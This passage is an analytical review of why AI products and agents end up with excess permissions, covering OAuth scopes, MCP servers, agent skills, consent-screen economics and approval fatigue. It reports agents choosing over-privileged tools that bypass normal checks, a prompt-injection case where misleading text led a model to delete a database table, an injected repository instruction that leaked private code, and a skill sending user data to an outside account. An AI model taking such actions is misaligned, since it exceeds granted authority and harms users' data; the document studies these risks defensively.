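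For 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher level of access than the code appeared to use. The instructions for 47 servers called for complete control of the database, but 31 of those servers only read data or added new records. One server's instructions recommended an account with unlimited permissions, although its code only read three tables of background information.

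Ma and colleagues demonstrated the risk with a reporting server that was supposed only to read data but had an administrator's credentials. An ordinary query worked as intended, but when they gave the AI model misleading text, it chose an administrative command. The database, which would have rejected that command from a read-only account, ran it and deleted a table of users' names and email addresses.

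The 81.5% figure may overstate the problem for some servers. Many database tools let the AI model write its own queries, and the comparison leaves out queries that are written only when the server runs. A server meant for administering databases could look over-privileged because its code contains no administrative commands. The study also examined instructions, not live installations, and a careful user could have created a more limited account. On the other hand, the three levels are coarse, so a server that reads one table but has access to all of them would pass.

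MCP servers on a user's own computer often have no list of permissions to compare. They typically run with few barriers between them and the rest of the machine, so installing one can give it access to most of what the user can reach. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 servers for operations that use sensitive resources:

| Resource | Servers that used it | Share |
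|---|---|---|
| Network connections | 1,438 | 56% |
| System functions, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Li and colleagues describe these as threats, but a server that fetches web pages has to use the network. Their study shows which powers the servers used but does not test whether they needed them. If these counts are roughly complete, about three quarters of the servers used none of the file operations the researchers looked for. Any of those servers that ran locally without restrictions could still have read the user's files.

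### Agent skills

Some agents can also load "skills", packages of written instructions and code for a particular kind of task. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) identified 94 skills that requested permissions far beyond their stated function. It gives the example of a made-up code-tidying skill that requests permission to read and write every file on the computer and connect to any website.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines need more strictly, by what the user has asked for at that moment. Reading a project's history may be necessary for one request and excessive for the next. The software maps the actions in a skill, writes sample requests the skill should handle, and runs them. It then repeats each run without the suspicious action. It counts the action as over-privileged if the request still succeeds or if the user's words never authorised the action.

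Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (just under 10%) took at least one such action. One skill tracked the user's working hours and produced a chart. When the user asked for the chart, the skill also instructed the agent to send the report, details of the computer and the user's recent commands to an outside Telegram account.

That 10% is much lower than the rates for add-ons and database servers, but Wu and colleagues counted unnecessary actions rather than unnecessary access. A skill that could read every file but opened only the right one wouldn't count toward the 10%, even though it would have too much access under least privilege.

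### Other security flaws

Several studies of the same products report alarming figures that have little to do with excess permissions. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

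The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The flaws fell into nine types, which concerned how a server checks who is connecting and where it sends the user's authorization. None of the types was a request for unnecessary scopes, so these results don't show whether the servers had more access than they needed.

Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 MCP servers connected onward to another service, such as the note-taking product Notion, and obtained their own tokens there. A user who connects an AI product this way also gives the company that runs the server access to their account on that service. The study did not examine which scopes those companies requested.

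The database study similarly mixes excess permissions with another security problem. It found working passwords or other credentials written into the code of 46 servers, or 18.1%, which is dangerous whatever the credentials allow.

*Is It Safe to Share Your Files?* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 70% of 4,732 Google add-ons were potentially vulnerable to attacks that exploit Google's rules for shared files. For example, an add-on could learn who else had access to a document when Google hid that information from the user. The paper shares an author and a subject with the study of excess permissions, but the 70% measures exposure to these attacks and is not a second estimate of over-privileged add-ons to compare with the 56%.

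### What the counts show about defaults

These studies show that connected apps start with broad access too often for a few careless developers to be the cause. They are weaker evidence about who chose that default, because a developer can set a narrow one only if the platform offers it, and the studies differ on how often platforms did.

| Source | What counted as excess | Share | Could the developer have asked for less? |
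|---|---|---|---|
| Wan, Yan and colleagues | Operations that the add-on's features do not use | 56% of add-ons | Yes in at least 12 of the 50 cases inspected |
| Offroad, in Help Net Security | Permissions beyond the app's stated function | 23% of listings | Often on Workspace, according to Offroad |
| Ma and colleagues | A higher level of database access than the code uses | 81.5% of database servers | Yes, by recommending a more limited database account |

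The database servers are the strongest evidence that developers choose broad access even when they have an alternative. Databases have long let owners create read-only accounts, and the setup instructions could have recommended one. The finding may not apply to email and calendar assistants, whose developers must choose from a fixed list of scopes and often have to pass a review.

The figures on requests are also weak evidence of what users would accept. Google lets people untick some scopes, but a marketplace listing doesn't show how many did. Employers' records show which permissions an app ended up with, but Material did not report which ones the app had requested. Comparing the requested and granted permissions would show how often users grant less than an app requests when they can.

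The high share of dormant apps is to be expected if authorizations last until somebody revokes them. But Material's figures come from a single platform and include no comparison with one where access expires after a fixed period. They can't show how much unused access an expiry date would remove, or how many people would have to reconnect apps they still wanted.

None of the counts shows why a developer requested the access. A developer who requests access to a user's whole Drive to save a single file may have copied an example, planned a feature that was never built, or wanted to avoid showing a second consent screen later, and the marketplace listing would look the same in each case.

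## Activation metrics and the cost of asking twice

Every consent screen gives a new user a chance to leave. Software companies track how many people sign up and then leave before getting anything out of the product. A developer who wants to keep those people may put every permission into the first request to avoid interrupting them later.

This would explain many of the broad requests in marketplace listings, but it is hard to test because companies rarely publish what happens at their consent screens. Most of the evidence comes from phone apps, old advice to Facebook developers and the approval prompts of a coding tool.

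### How companies define activation

Activation is the point at which a new user first gets the product's main benefit. In *What is a good activation rate*, Lenny Rachitsky gives the usual formula, which divides the number of users who reach an activation milestone by the number who complete sign-up. Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter about building products, recommends choosing the earliest milestone that shows users the product's value and predicts whether they will stay, such as publishing a first design, logging a first day of meals or moving a first meeting.

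Rachitsky and Yuriy Timen, an adviser to growing companies, surveyed Rachitsky's readers and received more than 500 responses. The median activation rate was 25% and the average was 34%. These are loose benchmarks, because readers chose whether to respond and each company chose which milestone counted as activation.

Amplitude's *Benchmark your product* defines activation differently, as the share of new users who return on a particular day after their first visit. For the median product, that share is 1.95% on day seven. Amplitude sells analytics software, and its figures come from the recorded behaviour of users at more than 2,500 companies. The 25% and the 2% don't conflict, but a team that compared its own rate with the wrong one would misjudge its performance.

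Teams also measure time to value, which is how long a new user waits for the first real benefit. Amplitude's *time to value drives user retention* distinguishes this from the time a user takes to complete a set-up step. For example, connecting a mailbox completes a step, but the user benefits only when they read a summary that saves them work.

Amplitude reports that 69% of products with strong activation in the first week also kept an unusually high share of their users for three months. The company takes this as evidence that speed drives retention. It may be partly right, but a product that people badly need would do well on both measures even if set-up were slow. Amplitude's success stories are weaker evidence, and one says that a customer's churn (the rate at which users leave) "dropped 183%", which is impossible.

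The choice of activation milestone can affect which permissions a product needs on the first day. A calendar assistant whose milestone is the first moved meeting needs permission to edit events before any user can reach that milestone. If the team chose the first useful suggestion instead, the assistant could start with permission to read the calendar and ask for permission to edit later.

### Why connecting an account matters

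An email summariser can't summarise anything until the user connects a mailbox. For this kind of product, anyone who leaves at the consent screen counts as a failed activation, even if they liked the rest of the product.

Buffer's *A Closer Look at Activation* gives some idea of how many people stop when asked to connect an account. Buffer schedules social media posts, so a user has to connect a profile before it can publish anything. About 40% of new users activated, which Buffer defined as creating at least one post within 14 days. Among those who did not activate and had not signed up through a social media account, 61% never connected a profile. Some of them had probably lost interest already, so a better connection screen would not have kept them all.

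*Snyk's Journey from CLI to GitHub Integration* (Podjarny, 2016) describes how Snyk, a product that finds security flaws in software, originally ran in a terminal. Many visitors gave up when they had to leave the browser to use it. Connecting to GitHub let them test all their projects with one click, and far fewer left at that point. But GitHub's permissions were so coarse that Snyk had to request full access to every repository, the folders in which developers keep their code, when it needed only a specific set of files. Podjarny, Snyk's co-founder, called this the most common complaint Snyk received and "the biggest drop off point in our flow".

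Snyk also had trouble with asking twice. It used one GitHub consent screen to sign people in and another to get access to their code, and the repetition confused users. The company kept both screens and added an explanatory page between them. Podjarny gives no figures for either problem, so it's unclear which drove away more users.

Timing gives developers another reason to ask early. According to Facebook, most people who sign in to an app through Facebook do so within five minutes of first using it, and more than 90% do so on the first day. A developer who waits until the second week to request more access can ask only the people who come back.

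Activation doesn't require a broad first request. The user sees one consent screen whether the request is broad or narrow. A broad request saves a screen only later, after the user has activated, so it can't raise the activation rate, but it could lower it if it puts some people off.

### One broad request or two smaller ones

A hypothetical AI assistant summarises a Gmail inbox, and its developer plans to add a feature that sorts and labels messages. The developer can request gmail.modify at the start, which covers both features, or request gmail.readonly first and ask for gmail.modify when the user tries to sort their mail. The second approach requires re-consent, which means asking an existing user to approve further scopes.

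Suppose that 80% of new users accept the narrow request and 76% accept the broad one. Summaries are worth 10 to the developer for each user who connects. Half of those users later want the sorting feature, which is worth another 10. If the developer has to ask these users again, 60% accept.

| For every 100 sign-ups | Narrow request first | Broad request first |
|---|---|---|
| Connect their mailbox | 80 | 76 |
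| Later want the sorting feature | 40 | 38 |
| Get the sorting feature | 24 | 38 |
| Grant access they never want to use | 0 | 38 |
| Value to the company | 1,040 | 1,140 |
| Value per sign-up | 10.4 | 11.4 |

The broad request comes out ahead because 14 more people end up using the sorting feature, which adds 140, while losing four users at the start subtracts only 40.

The activation rate, by contrast, favors the narrow request. If the team counts a first summary as activation, up to 80 in every 100 people activate with the narrow request and up to 76 with the broad one. The case for the broad request depends on what users do later, which a company would see only by tracking how many people adopt a second feature or how much revenue each sign-up brings.

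The broad request also creates a lot of unused access, because half of the 76 people who accept it never want the sorting feature. The company's calculation doesn't include any harm to those people if someone steals its tokens.

In general, the broad request wins if its acceptance rate, divided by the narrow one's, is greater than

(1 + s × r) ÷ (1 + s)

where s is the share of users who later want the second feature and r is the share of those who accept the second prompt. The formula assumes the two features are worth the same. Here it gives 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.87. The broad request can therefore lose up to 13% of the people who would have accepted the narrow one before it becomes the worse choice.

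Changing any one of four assumptions far enough reverses the result:

| Assumption | In the example | The narrow request wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accept the broad request | 76% | Below about 69% |
| Share who accept the second prompt | 60% | Above 85% |
| Share who later want the second feature | 50% | Below about 14% |
| Value of the second feature | 10 | Below about 2.9 |

The third row matters for developers who request access for features they have not built yet. If only one user in ten will ever want the feature, asking at the start for the permission it needs loses more than it gains, even by the company's own measures.

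The example omits some drawbacks of asking twice. Adding a restricted scope later can require another platform review, which favours asking for everything at once. A user who refuses the second prompt might also be annoyed enough to leave altogether. However, the developer can ask again after a refusal, when the user next tries the feature.

Tick boxes would also change the calculation. Suppose the second feature used Google Calendar instead of Gmail. The four people put off by the calendar request could then untick it and keep their summaries. If they all did so and nobody else changed their mind, the broad request would yield 11.8 per sign-up instead of 11.4. The developer would risk less by asking for too much, though some people who would have accepted the whole request might also untick the calendar.

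### How often people refuse

The 60% figure for the second prompt is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Nobody seems to have published acceptance rates for OAuth re-consent. Data on phone permissions is the closest substitute, because a phone app often asks for a permission when the user first tries the feature that needs it.

*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues at the University of Toronto and Google, 2021) used an app to record the permission decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries and regions made on their own phones over 30 days. Participants refused permission in 16.7% of about 36,000 decisions.

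That figure includes changes people made in the phone's settings menu, where 40% of decisions were to withdraw a permission. Excluding those changes, users refused about 15% of prompts. If 85% of users accepted the second prompt in the Gmail example, the narrow and broad requests would be worth the same.

People refused calendar access 25% of the time, contacts 19%, and storage 12%. The refusal rate also varied by country, from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina. A second prompt is therefore a bigger risk for a calendar assistant with customers in Argentina than for a file tool with customers in the United States.

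The participants' reasons suggest that many of them thought about whether the app needed the access. For 25% of refusals, they said they did not use the relevant feature, and for 23% they said the app shouldn't need the permission. The most common reason for refusing, at 27%, was that they could always grant the permission later. The most common reason for accepting was that they wanted a feature that needed it. People should therefore accept a second prompt more often than average if it appears when they press "Sort my inbox", because they have just asked for the feature.

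Participants would also have preferred to grant access temporarily in 24% of the cases where they accepted. The newest version of Android at the time let people allow location access only while using the app, and two thirds of those who granted location on that version chose this option. Many people who accept a lasting permission would evidently choose a more limited one if they could.

Everyone in the sample had clicked on an online advert and agreed to let an app monitor their phone for $10, and 77% of the American participants were under 40. People with strong views about privacy probably didn't sign up, so the general public may refuse more often.

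OAuth prompts also take more effort than Android's. On a phone, the user taps a box without leaving the app, while an AI integration may require them to sign in on another company's page. I expect fewer people to get through, but 60% still looks pessimistic for a prompt triggered by something the user has tried to do.

### Timing and explanations

Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests that the app explained and 15.4% of those it didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for country, type of permission and several other factors. At first sight, a developer could halve refusals by adding a one-sentence explanation.

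The 7.1% leaves out some refusals, however. Some apps display their explanation in a box of their own, with a "Not now" button. If the user presses it, the app never makes the official Android request, so the study did not count a refusal. The researchers found 540 of these hidden refusals in English alone, compared with only 1,804 explanations that preceded a recorded decision. If the 540 are additional to those 1,804, and each is treated as a separate refused request, the refusal rate for explained requests rises from 7% to about 28%. That is probably too high, since one person may have pressed "Not now" many times in the same app. Including the hidden refusals would add only about one percentage point to the overall refusal rate, but it changes the rate for explained requests enough that the field data can't settle whether explanations help.

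*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence on this point, from an experiment with interactive imitations of 30 Android apps. Each app had four versions. The permission request appeared either when the app opened or when the user reached the relevant feature, and came either with or without a reason. A typical reason was that the app needed the camera to take new photos. The 473 participants were recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each tried four apps, one in each version, and said whether they would grant the permission.

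| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Request when the app opens | 74% | About 89% |
| Request when the feature needs it | About 81% | 92% |

Elbitar and colleagues report the 74% and 92% figures in their text. The other two follow from their estimates that giving a reason multiplied the odds of acceptance by 2.73 and asking in context multiplied them by 1.48.

Most of the gap between 74% and 92% comes from the explanation, which a developer can add to an early request just as easily. When both early and late requests included a reason, waiting raised acceptance by only about three percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence for explaining requests and weaker evidence for delaying them. It did not vary how much access an app requested, so it can't show whether broader requests put people off.

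The participants also had little at stake, because they were using imitation apps and only said what they would do. When asked to recall the reason they had seen, they were right just 49% of the time. The explanations may have worked partly because seeing any explanation was reassuring. If so, a developer could use a vague one to get users to accept an unnecessarily broad request.

Few developers used even the simple version. When the researchers ran popular Android apps automatically, 70% of the 2,569 requests they triggered appeared as the app opened, and only 16% came with a reason. The 70% figure is probably too high, because the testing software often could not get past login screens to the features behind them.

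### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The table shows what the narrow request in the Gmail example would yield if people accepted its second prompt at the rates these sources report. The broad request still yields 11.4.

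| Source of the acceptance rate | Accept the second prompt | Narrow request yields |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | 60% | 10.4 |
| Cao and colleagues, calendar requests | 75% | 11.0 |
| Cao and colleagues, prompts of all kinds | About 85% | 11.4 |
| Elbitar and colleagues, in context with a reason | 92% | 11.7 |
| Anthropic, coding agent prompts | 93% | 11.7 |

On these figures, asking twice lowers activation much less than the example assumed, and may not lower it at all. Anthropic's rate is the least comparable because it covers permission for single actions, requested from programmers who are waiting for a task to finish. Approving one command is also a smaller decision than giving a company lasting access to a mailbox.

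A high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has better evidence. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and during each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

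The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 5% is a very low refusal rate for an obviously dangerous command.

By August, users were approving 97% of ordinary prompts. Yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. People evidently still push back when they have one substantial decision to make. A single request for a further scope may be more like a plan than like the fiftieth request to approve a command. If so, users would consider it more carefully and accept it less than 93% of the time.

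Repeated prompts can also lead users to grant broader access than one well-chosen request would have. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe the same dilemma for agents in general. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, but the token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would be safer but might not cover the user's next task. Parkinson and colleagues expect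 users to approve broad increases in access so they can keep working. They cite Anthropic's 93% figure and did not run their own study.

If a task needs three further permissions and each has a 92% chance of acceptance, the user grants all three only 78% of the time, which is below the 85% at which the narrow approach breaks even. This assumes the three decisions are independent. Someone who accepts the first prompt will probably accept the next, so the true figure would be higher. Still, each request gives the user another chance to refuse, and an agent with varied tasks may need many more permissions than an email summariser. Step-up authorization, which starts with few scopes and adds more as actions require them, therefore suits a product with one or two extra features better than an agent that often needs new permissions.

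### Does a broad request put people off?

So far the broad request has lost only four of every hundred users. Critics of broad requests would dispute that figure, arguing that new users have no reason yet to trust the product and that many will leave when an assistant they wanted for summaries asks for permission to send and delete their mail.

For years, Facebook advised developers to ask for fewer permissions. Its *Requesting & Revoking Permissions* warned of "a significant drop off" in completed logins for apps that asked for more than four. Facebook's *login review* (2014), a post about its review of apps, added that people were often more likely to log in to an app when it asked for fewer permissions. The company attributed the first claim to its own research but published no figures or method with either. It also had an interest in smaller requests, because people who distrusted the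 login button would stop using it.

The company's best-known example doesn't isolate the effect of permissions. Facebook (2013) reported that more than 90% of people completed the login for Lyft, a ride-hailing app that asked only for a public profile, a friend list and an email address. But Lyft also followed the rest of Facebook's checklist of good practice, and someone who needs a ride home is unusually motivated to finish signing up.

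Cao and colleagues' data allow a rough test of the argument. People refused 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones. If new users refuse the broad Gmail request at the first rate and the narrow one at the second, the narrow request comes out ahead, 11.4 to 11.0, even if only 60% accept the second prompt.

That result depends on when the researchers asked about expectations. They asked just after each decision, and someone who has refused a request may be more inclined to call it unexpected. They also asked people at installation which permissions they thought the app would need. By that measure, the refusal rates were much closer, at 14.2% for unexpected requests and 10.2% for expected ones. With those rates, the broad request comes out ahead, 12.9 to 11.7. Asking at installation avoids the bias but misses whatever people learned about the app before the request appeared.

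A broad scope puts people off only if they notice it, and it may look much like a narrow one. In the Gmail example, both requests put a single item on the consent screen, and they differ only in wording that a user in a hurry may not read. Snyk's users did notice, but they were programmers deciding whether to hand over their source code.

An email assistant could settle the matter with a field experiment that shows half its new users a request for gmail.readonly and the other half a request for gmail.modify, keeping everything else the same. It would then count how many in each group connected, activated and later used the extra features. No company appears to have published such a test. The nearest public example is Google Play's *Eyecon improves registration conversion by 30%*, which describes a caller ID app that randomly varied its sign-up process to test removing steps such as introductory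 videos. The result supports the general belief that fewer steps help, but the experiment did not test the breadth of a permission.

The link between broad scopes and activation is therefore an inference. Companies have a clear incentive to interrupt users less often, and the Gmail example shows how that incentive could lead a developer to ask for too much. Measured acceptance rates suggest that the advantage of broad requests is small, and narrower requests could easily do better. A developer who has never tested the two requests may be collecting excess access for no commercial gain.

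## Technical reasons for broad and lasting requests

Some AI products need broad or lasting access to work. Searching a whole mailbox, preparing a report overnight and carrying out whatever task a user thinks of next all require more access than summarising one message. But developers also request access that no feature needs, because the platform bundles permissions together, a tool sets the scopes automatically, or they misunderstand what a permission covers.

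### Searching a whole mailbox

Suppose a user asks an email assistant when the landlord promised to fix the boiler. The landlord wrote "I'll have the heating sorted by Friday", so a search for "boiler" misses the message. AI products can solve this problem with an index. Software converts every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, stores the lists, and compares them with each question the user asks.

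A mailbox might hold 40,000 messages. If the assistant can fetch 50 a second, reading them all takes over 13 minutes, which is too long for someone waiting for an answer. The product therefore builds the index in the background soon after the user connects, and must read new messages as they arrive to keep it current. This requires a refresh token and permission to read the entire mailbox.

A search feature can build its index with the gmail.readonly scope, so it is no reason to request gmail.modify, which also lets an app change mail.

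Some assistants can do without an index. An AI model can generate several searches, such as "boiler", "heating" and "landlord", run them through Gmail's own search while the user waits, and open only the most promising results. This requires the same scope, because Gmail has no scope for search results alone, but it doesn't require a refresh token or a stored copy of the mailbox. However, each question takes longer, and the search fails if the model doesn't choose the right words.

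Revoking access stops the product from reading new mail, but the index stays on the developer's servers until the developer deletes it.

### Working while the user is away

A product that moves clashing meetings overnight needs a refresh token to keep its access when no user is present. Many other products request refresh tokens to save people from signing in again. Without one, a programmer who uses a coding assistant all day might have to approve the same connection eight times if access tokens last an hour.

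Repeated sign-ins prompted a change to MCP. Some services issue a refresh token only if the product requests a scope called offline_access. Dawson (2026), in *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, reported that major MCP clients (the AI products that connect to MCP servers), including Claude and the code editors Cursor and VS Code, were not requesting it because they couldn't tell whether a service supported it. MCP adopted Dawson's proposal, and its July 2026 rules let a client request offline_access whenever the service that issues the tokens advertises it. That service still decides whether to grant a refresh token.

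Dawson treats offline_access, the scope for long-lived access, as the client's choice, because reading a file or calendar doesn't itself require a refresh token. MCP servers should therefore leave it off their lists of required scopes. But a refresh token gives a product the same lasting access whether the product requested it to avoid a few sign-ins or to work overnight.

The two uses are harder to separate with agents. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, points out that an agent's task may run for a long time, involve several systems and need further permissions along the way. The user may be asleep by the time the task finishes.

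### An agent's next task

Unlike the developer of a mail summariser, the developer of a general-purpose agent can't know from the start which scopes the agent will need, because the user decides what it will do and may want something quite different tomorrow.

In the GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, an assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's issues but has about 40. Its "classic" access token has the `repo` scope, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines as full access to public and private repositories.

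Later in the example, the user has 50 repositories. If every tool worked in every repository, the token would permit about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the summary would use two of them.

Attackers can exploit the spare access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository, which steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one that allowed the assistant only to read the repository it was summarising would have prevented the attack. The trouble with such a token comes when the user moves on to other work:

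| What the user asks for | What the assistant needs | Does the narrow token allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open issues in one repository | To read that repository | Yes |
| Fix a failing build in the same repository | To read and change its code | No |
| Work on a different repository | Access to the second repository | No |

For the second task, the user has to go back to GitHub and grant more access. After doing this a few times, many people would rather approve everything at once, much as users of coding agents tire of approval prompts. A developer who recommends the classic token in the set-up instructions saves users from having to return to GitHub each time.

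Unpredictable tasks are only part of the explanation. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a count in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code, and its author usually knows in advance what it will do. If nearly all workflows have too much access, many agents probably would too, even with predictable tasks.

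### When agents choose the stronger tool

Unneeded access would matter less if agents avoided their most powerful tools whenever weaker ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents behave this way.

The study had 544 scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools make the change through the personnel system's normal checks, and the other three bypass them, for example by writing directly to the employee database.

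Each weaker tool failed the first time the agent tried it, with a temporary error meant to imitate everyday faults. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all three weaker ones.

Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made agents much more likely to switch to a more privileged tool. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 53 scenarios. It did so as its first move in five of them, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

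Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After one such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 86% of harmful requests, up from 22%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. Training models specifically to prefer weaker tools worked better, cutting the rate for Qwen3-8B from 65% to 27%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models. They also counted agents that used a stronger tool after trying each weaker one only once. The original measure excludes these cases, although every weaker tool would have worked on a second attempt. The table shows their results for six of the models.

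| Model | Used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones | Used a stronger tool at any point | Finished the task without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% |

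Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful by the original measure, but it used a stronger tool in 87% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom did so, but it completed only 20% of the tasks with any tool. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Qwen3.5-397B completed 96%, mostly with more powerful tools than it needed. A developer comparing Claude and Qwen only on completed tasks would pick Qwen and have a reason to give it the stronger tools.

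Tool errors are a less convincing reason for broad access than they seem, because in tests by Parkinson and colleagues the agent could have finished the job by retrying a weaker tool. When the researchers removed the errors, the share of scenarios in which the agent used a stronger tool fell from 70% to 8% for Qwen3-8B and from 88% to 6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

In another test, each tool's description included a label showing whether the tool could read, write or administer and rating its power from 1 to 10. With the labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool too early in 19% of scenarios, down from 38%. Mostly, the model still switched to a stronger tool, but only after each weaker one had failed once. The labels worked better alongside an instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools. With both, the model finished 51% of tasks without a stronger tool, up from 19%, though it still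 used one in 39% of scenarios.

The stronger tools never failed in the simulation, which probably exaggerates their appeal. Neither study included the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so current agents may behave better. Every agent had all six tools from the start, so the studies measure what agents do with excess access and provide only indirect evidence of why developers ask for it.

### Scopes that bundle editing with deletion

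Even a developer who knows exactly what a product needs can choose only from the scopes a platform offers. Several of Google's scopes combine editing with deletion:

| Data | What the scope allows |
|---|---|
| Drive | Seeing, editing, creating and deleting all the user's files |
| Docs | Seeing, editing, creating and deleting all the user's documents |
| Calendar | Seeing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access |
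| Contacts | Seeing, editing, downloading and permanently deleting contacts |

An assistant that corrects spelling throughout a user's documents has to request permission to delete them, because permission to edit is bundled with permission to delete. Bundles like this probably account for much of the unneeded deletion access in Google Workspace add-ons.

There is a case for combining permission to edit files with permission to delete them. A program that can edit a document can also erase all of its text, so withholding deletion would give only partial protection. But Google has separated the two to some extent in Gmail, where the gmail.modify scope lets a product move messages to the trash but not delete them immediately and permanently. A similar scope for Drive would at least give users a chance to recover their files.

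Google Drive's narrower scopes limit either which files an app can access or what it can do with them. The drive.file scope covers fewer files, but Google's description of it still includes deleting them. The read-only scope rules out deletion but covers every file. Drive has no scope that lets an app edit files without also letting it delete them.

GitHub's older permission scopes can force an integration to request more access than it needs. Code Climate, which checks code quality, explains in *Setting GitHub OAuth Permission Levels* that it has to accept permission to write code because GitHub has no read-only version of the repo scope. Code Climate promises never to use that permission. Snyk's users complained about the same combination of read and write access. GitHub now offers narrower access through GitHub Apps, whose tokens can expire after an hour and cover only named repositories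 and permissions, but a developer would have to rebuild an older integration to use them.

Some developers inherit broad scopes from a supplier. Merge, for example, sells ready-made connections to other companies' services. Its *Why are specific scopes needed for file storage integrations* lists the full Drive scope as the one Merge uses to create a file or folder. The narrower drive.file scope also lets an app create files, but Merge serves many products, and some will need files that already exist. A single broad scope suits all of them, including those that only save their own files.

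### Scopes chosen automatically

Many Google add-ons run on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool. According to Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons*, Apps Script can set an add-on's scopes automatically by scanning its code for functions that need permission. This saves time, but the scopes may include full access to Gmail by default. Google requires developers of published add-ons to replace that scope with narrower ones. This rule doesn't cover unpublished scripts, such as those a company writes for its own staff.

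For documents and spreadsheets, the developer can narrow the automatically chosen permissions by adding the comment @OnlyCurrentDoc to the code. A Sheets add-on then gets access only to the open spreadsheet. Without the comment, it may request access to every spreadsheet in the user's Drive, even if it works on one at a time.

Google recommends that developers of published add-ons set their scopes by hand, but it also tells developers of add-ons for Docs, Sheets and similar products that they can often rely on automatic selection. A developer who relies on automatic selection and doesn't know about the comment will request too much access without having decided to. This could be one reason excess permissions were much more common in add-ons for Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms than in those for Gmail.

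### Copied code and misunderstood permissions

Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023), in *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, interviewed 19 phone app developers about how they chose permissions. All of them said that features and requirements came first. Many also described habits that can add permissions no feature needs:

- Some couldn't tell similar permissions apart, such as those for precise and approximate location, and requested all of them in case the app crashed without one.
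- Some copied code from the internet or from their own earlier projects, which can bring unused permissions with it. A few copied samples straight from Apple's or Google's documentation because they trusted it completely.
- Some added a permission because their programming software displayed an error or a warning.
- Many used libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and some of these required permissions of their own.

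One developer learned about a library's permissions only when Google Play showed a warning about them. "I have never put these permissions inside the app," the developer recalled thinking. The library still worked after the developer removed the permissions, so it had not needed them.

The developers rarely removed permissions once they had added them. A missing permission can crash the app, while an extra one causes no visible fault, so a developer who is unsure has a reason to include the permission. Similarly, a missing OAuth scope produces an error, while an unnecessary one goes unnoticed until somebody reviews the request.

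Libraries handle a good deal of sensitive data on phones. *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (2021) found that the share of apps whose libraries used at least one sensitive permission rose from 25.3% to 34.5% over the period studied. These figures measure use, some of which the apps may have needed.

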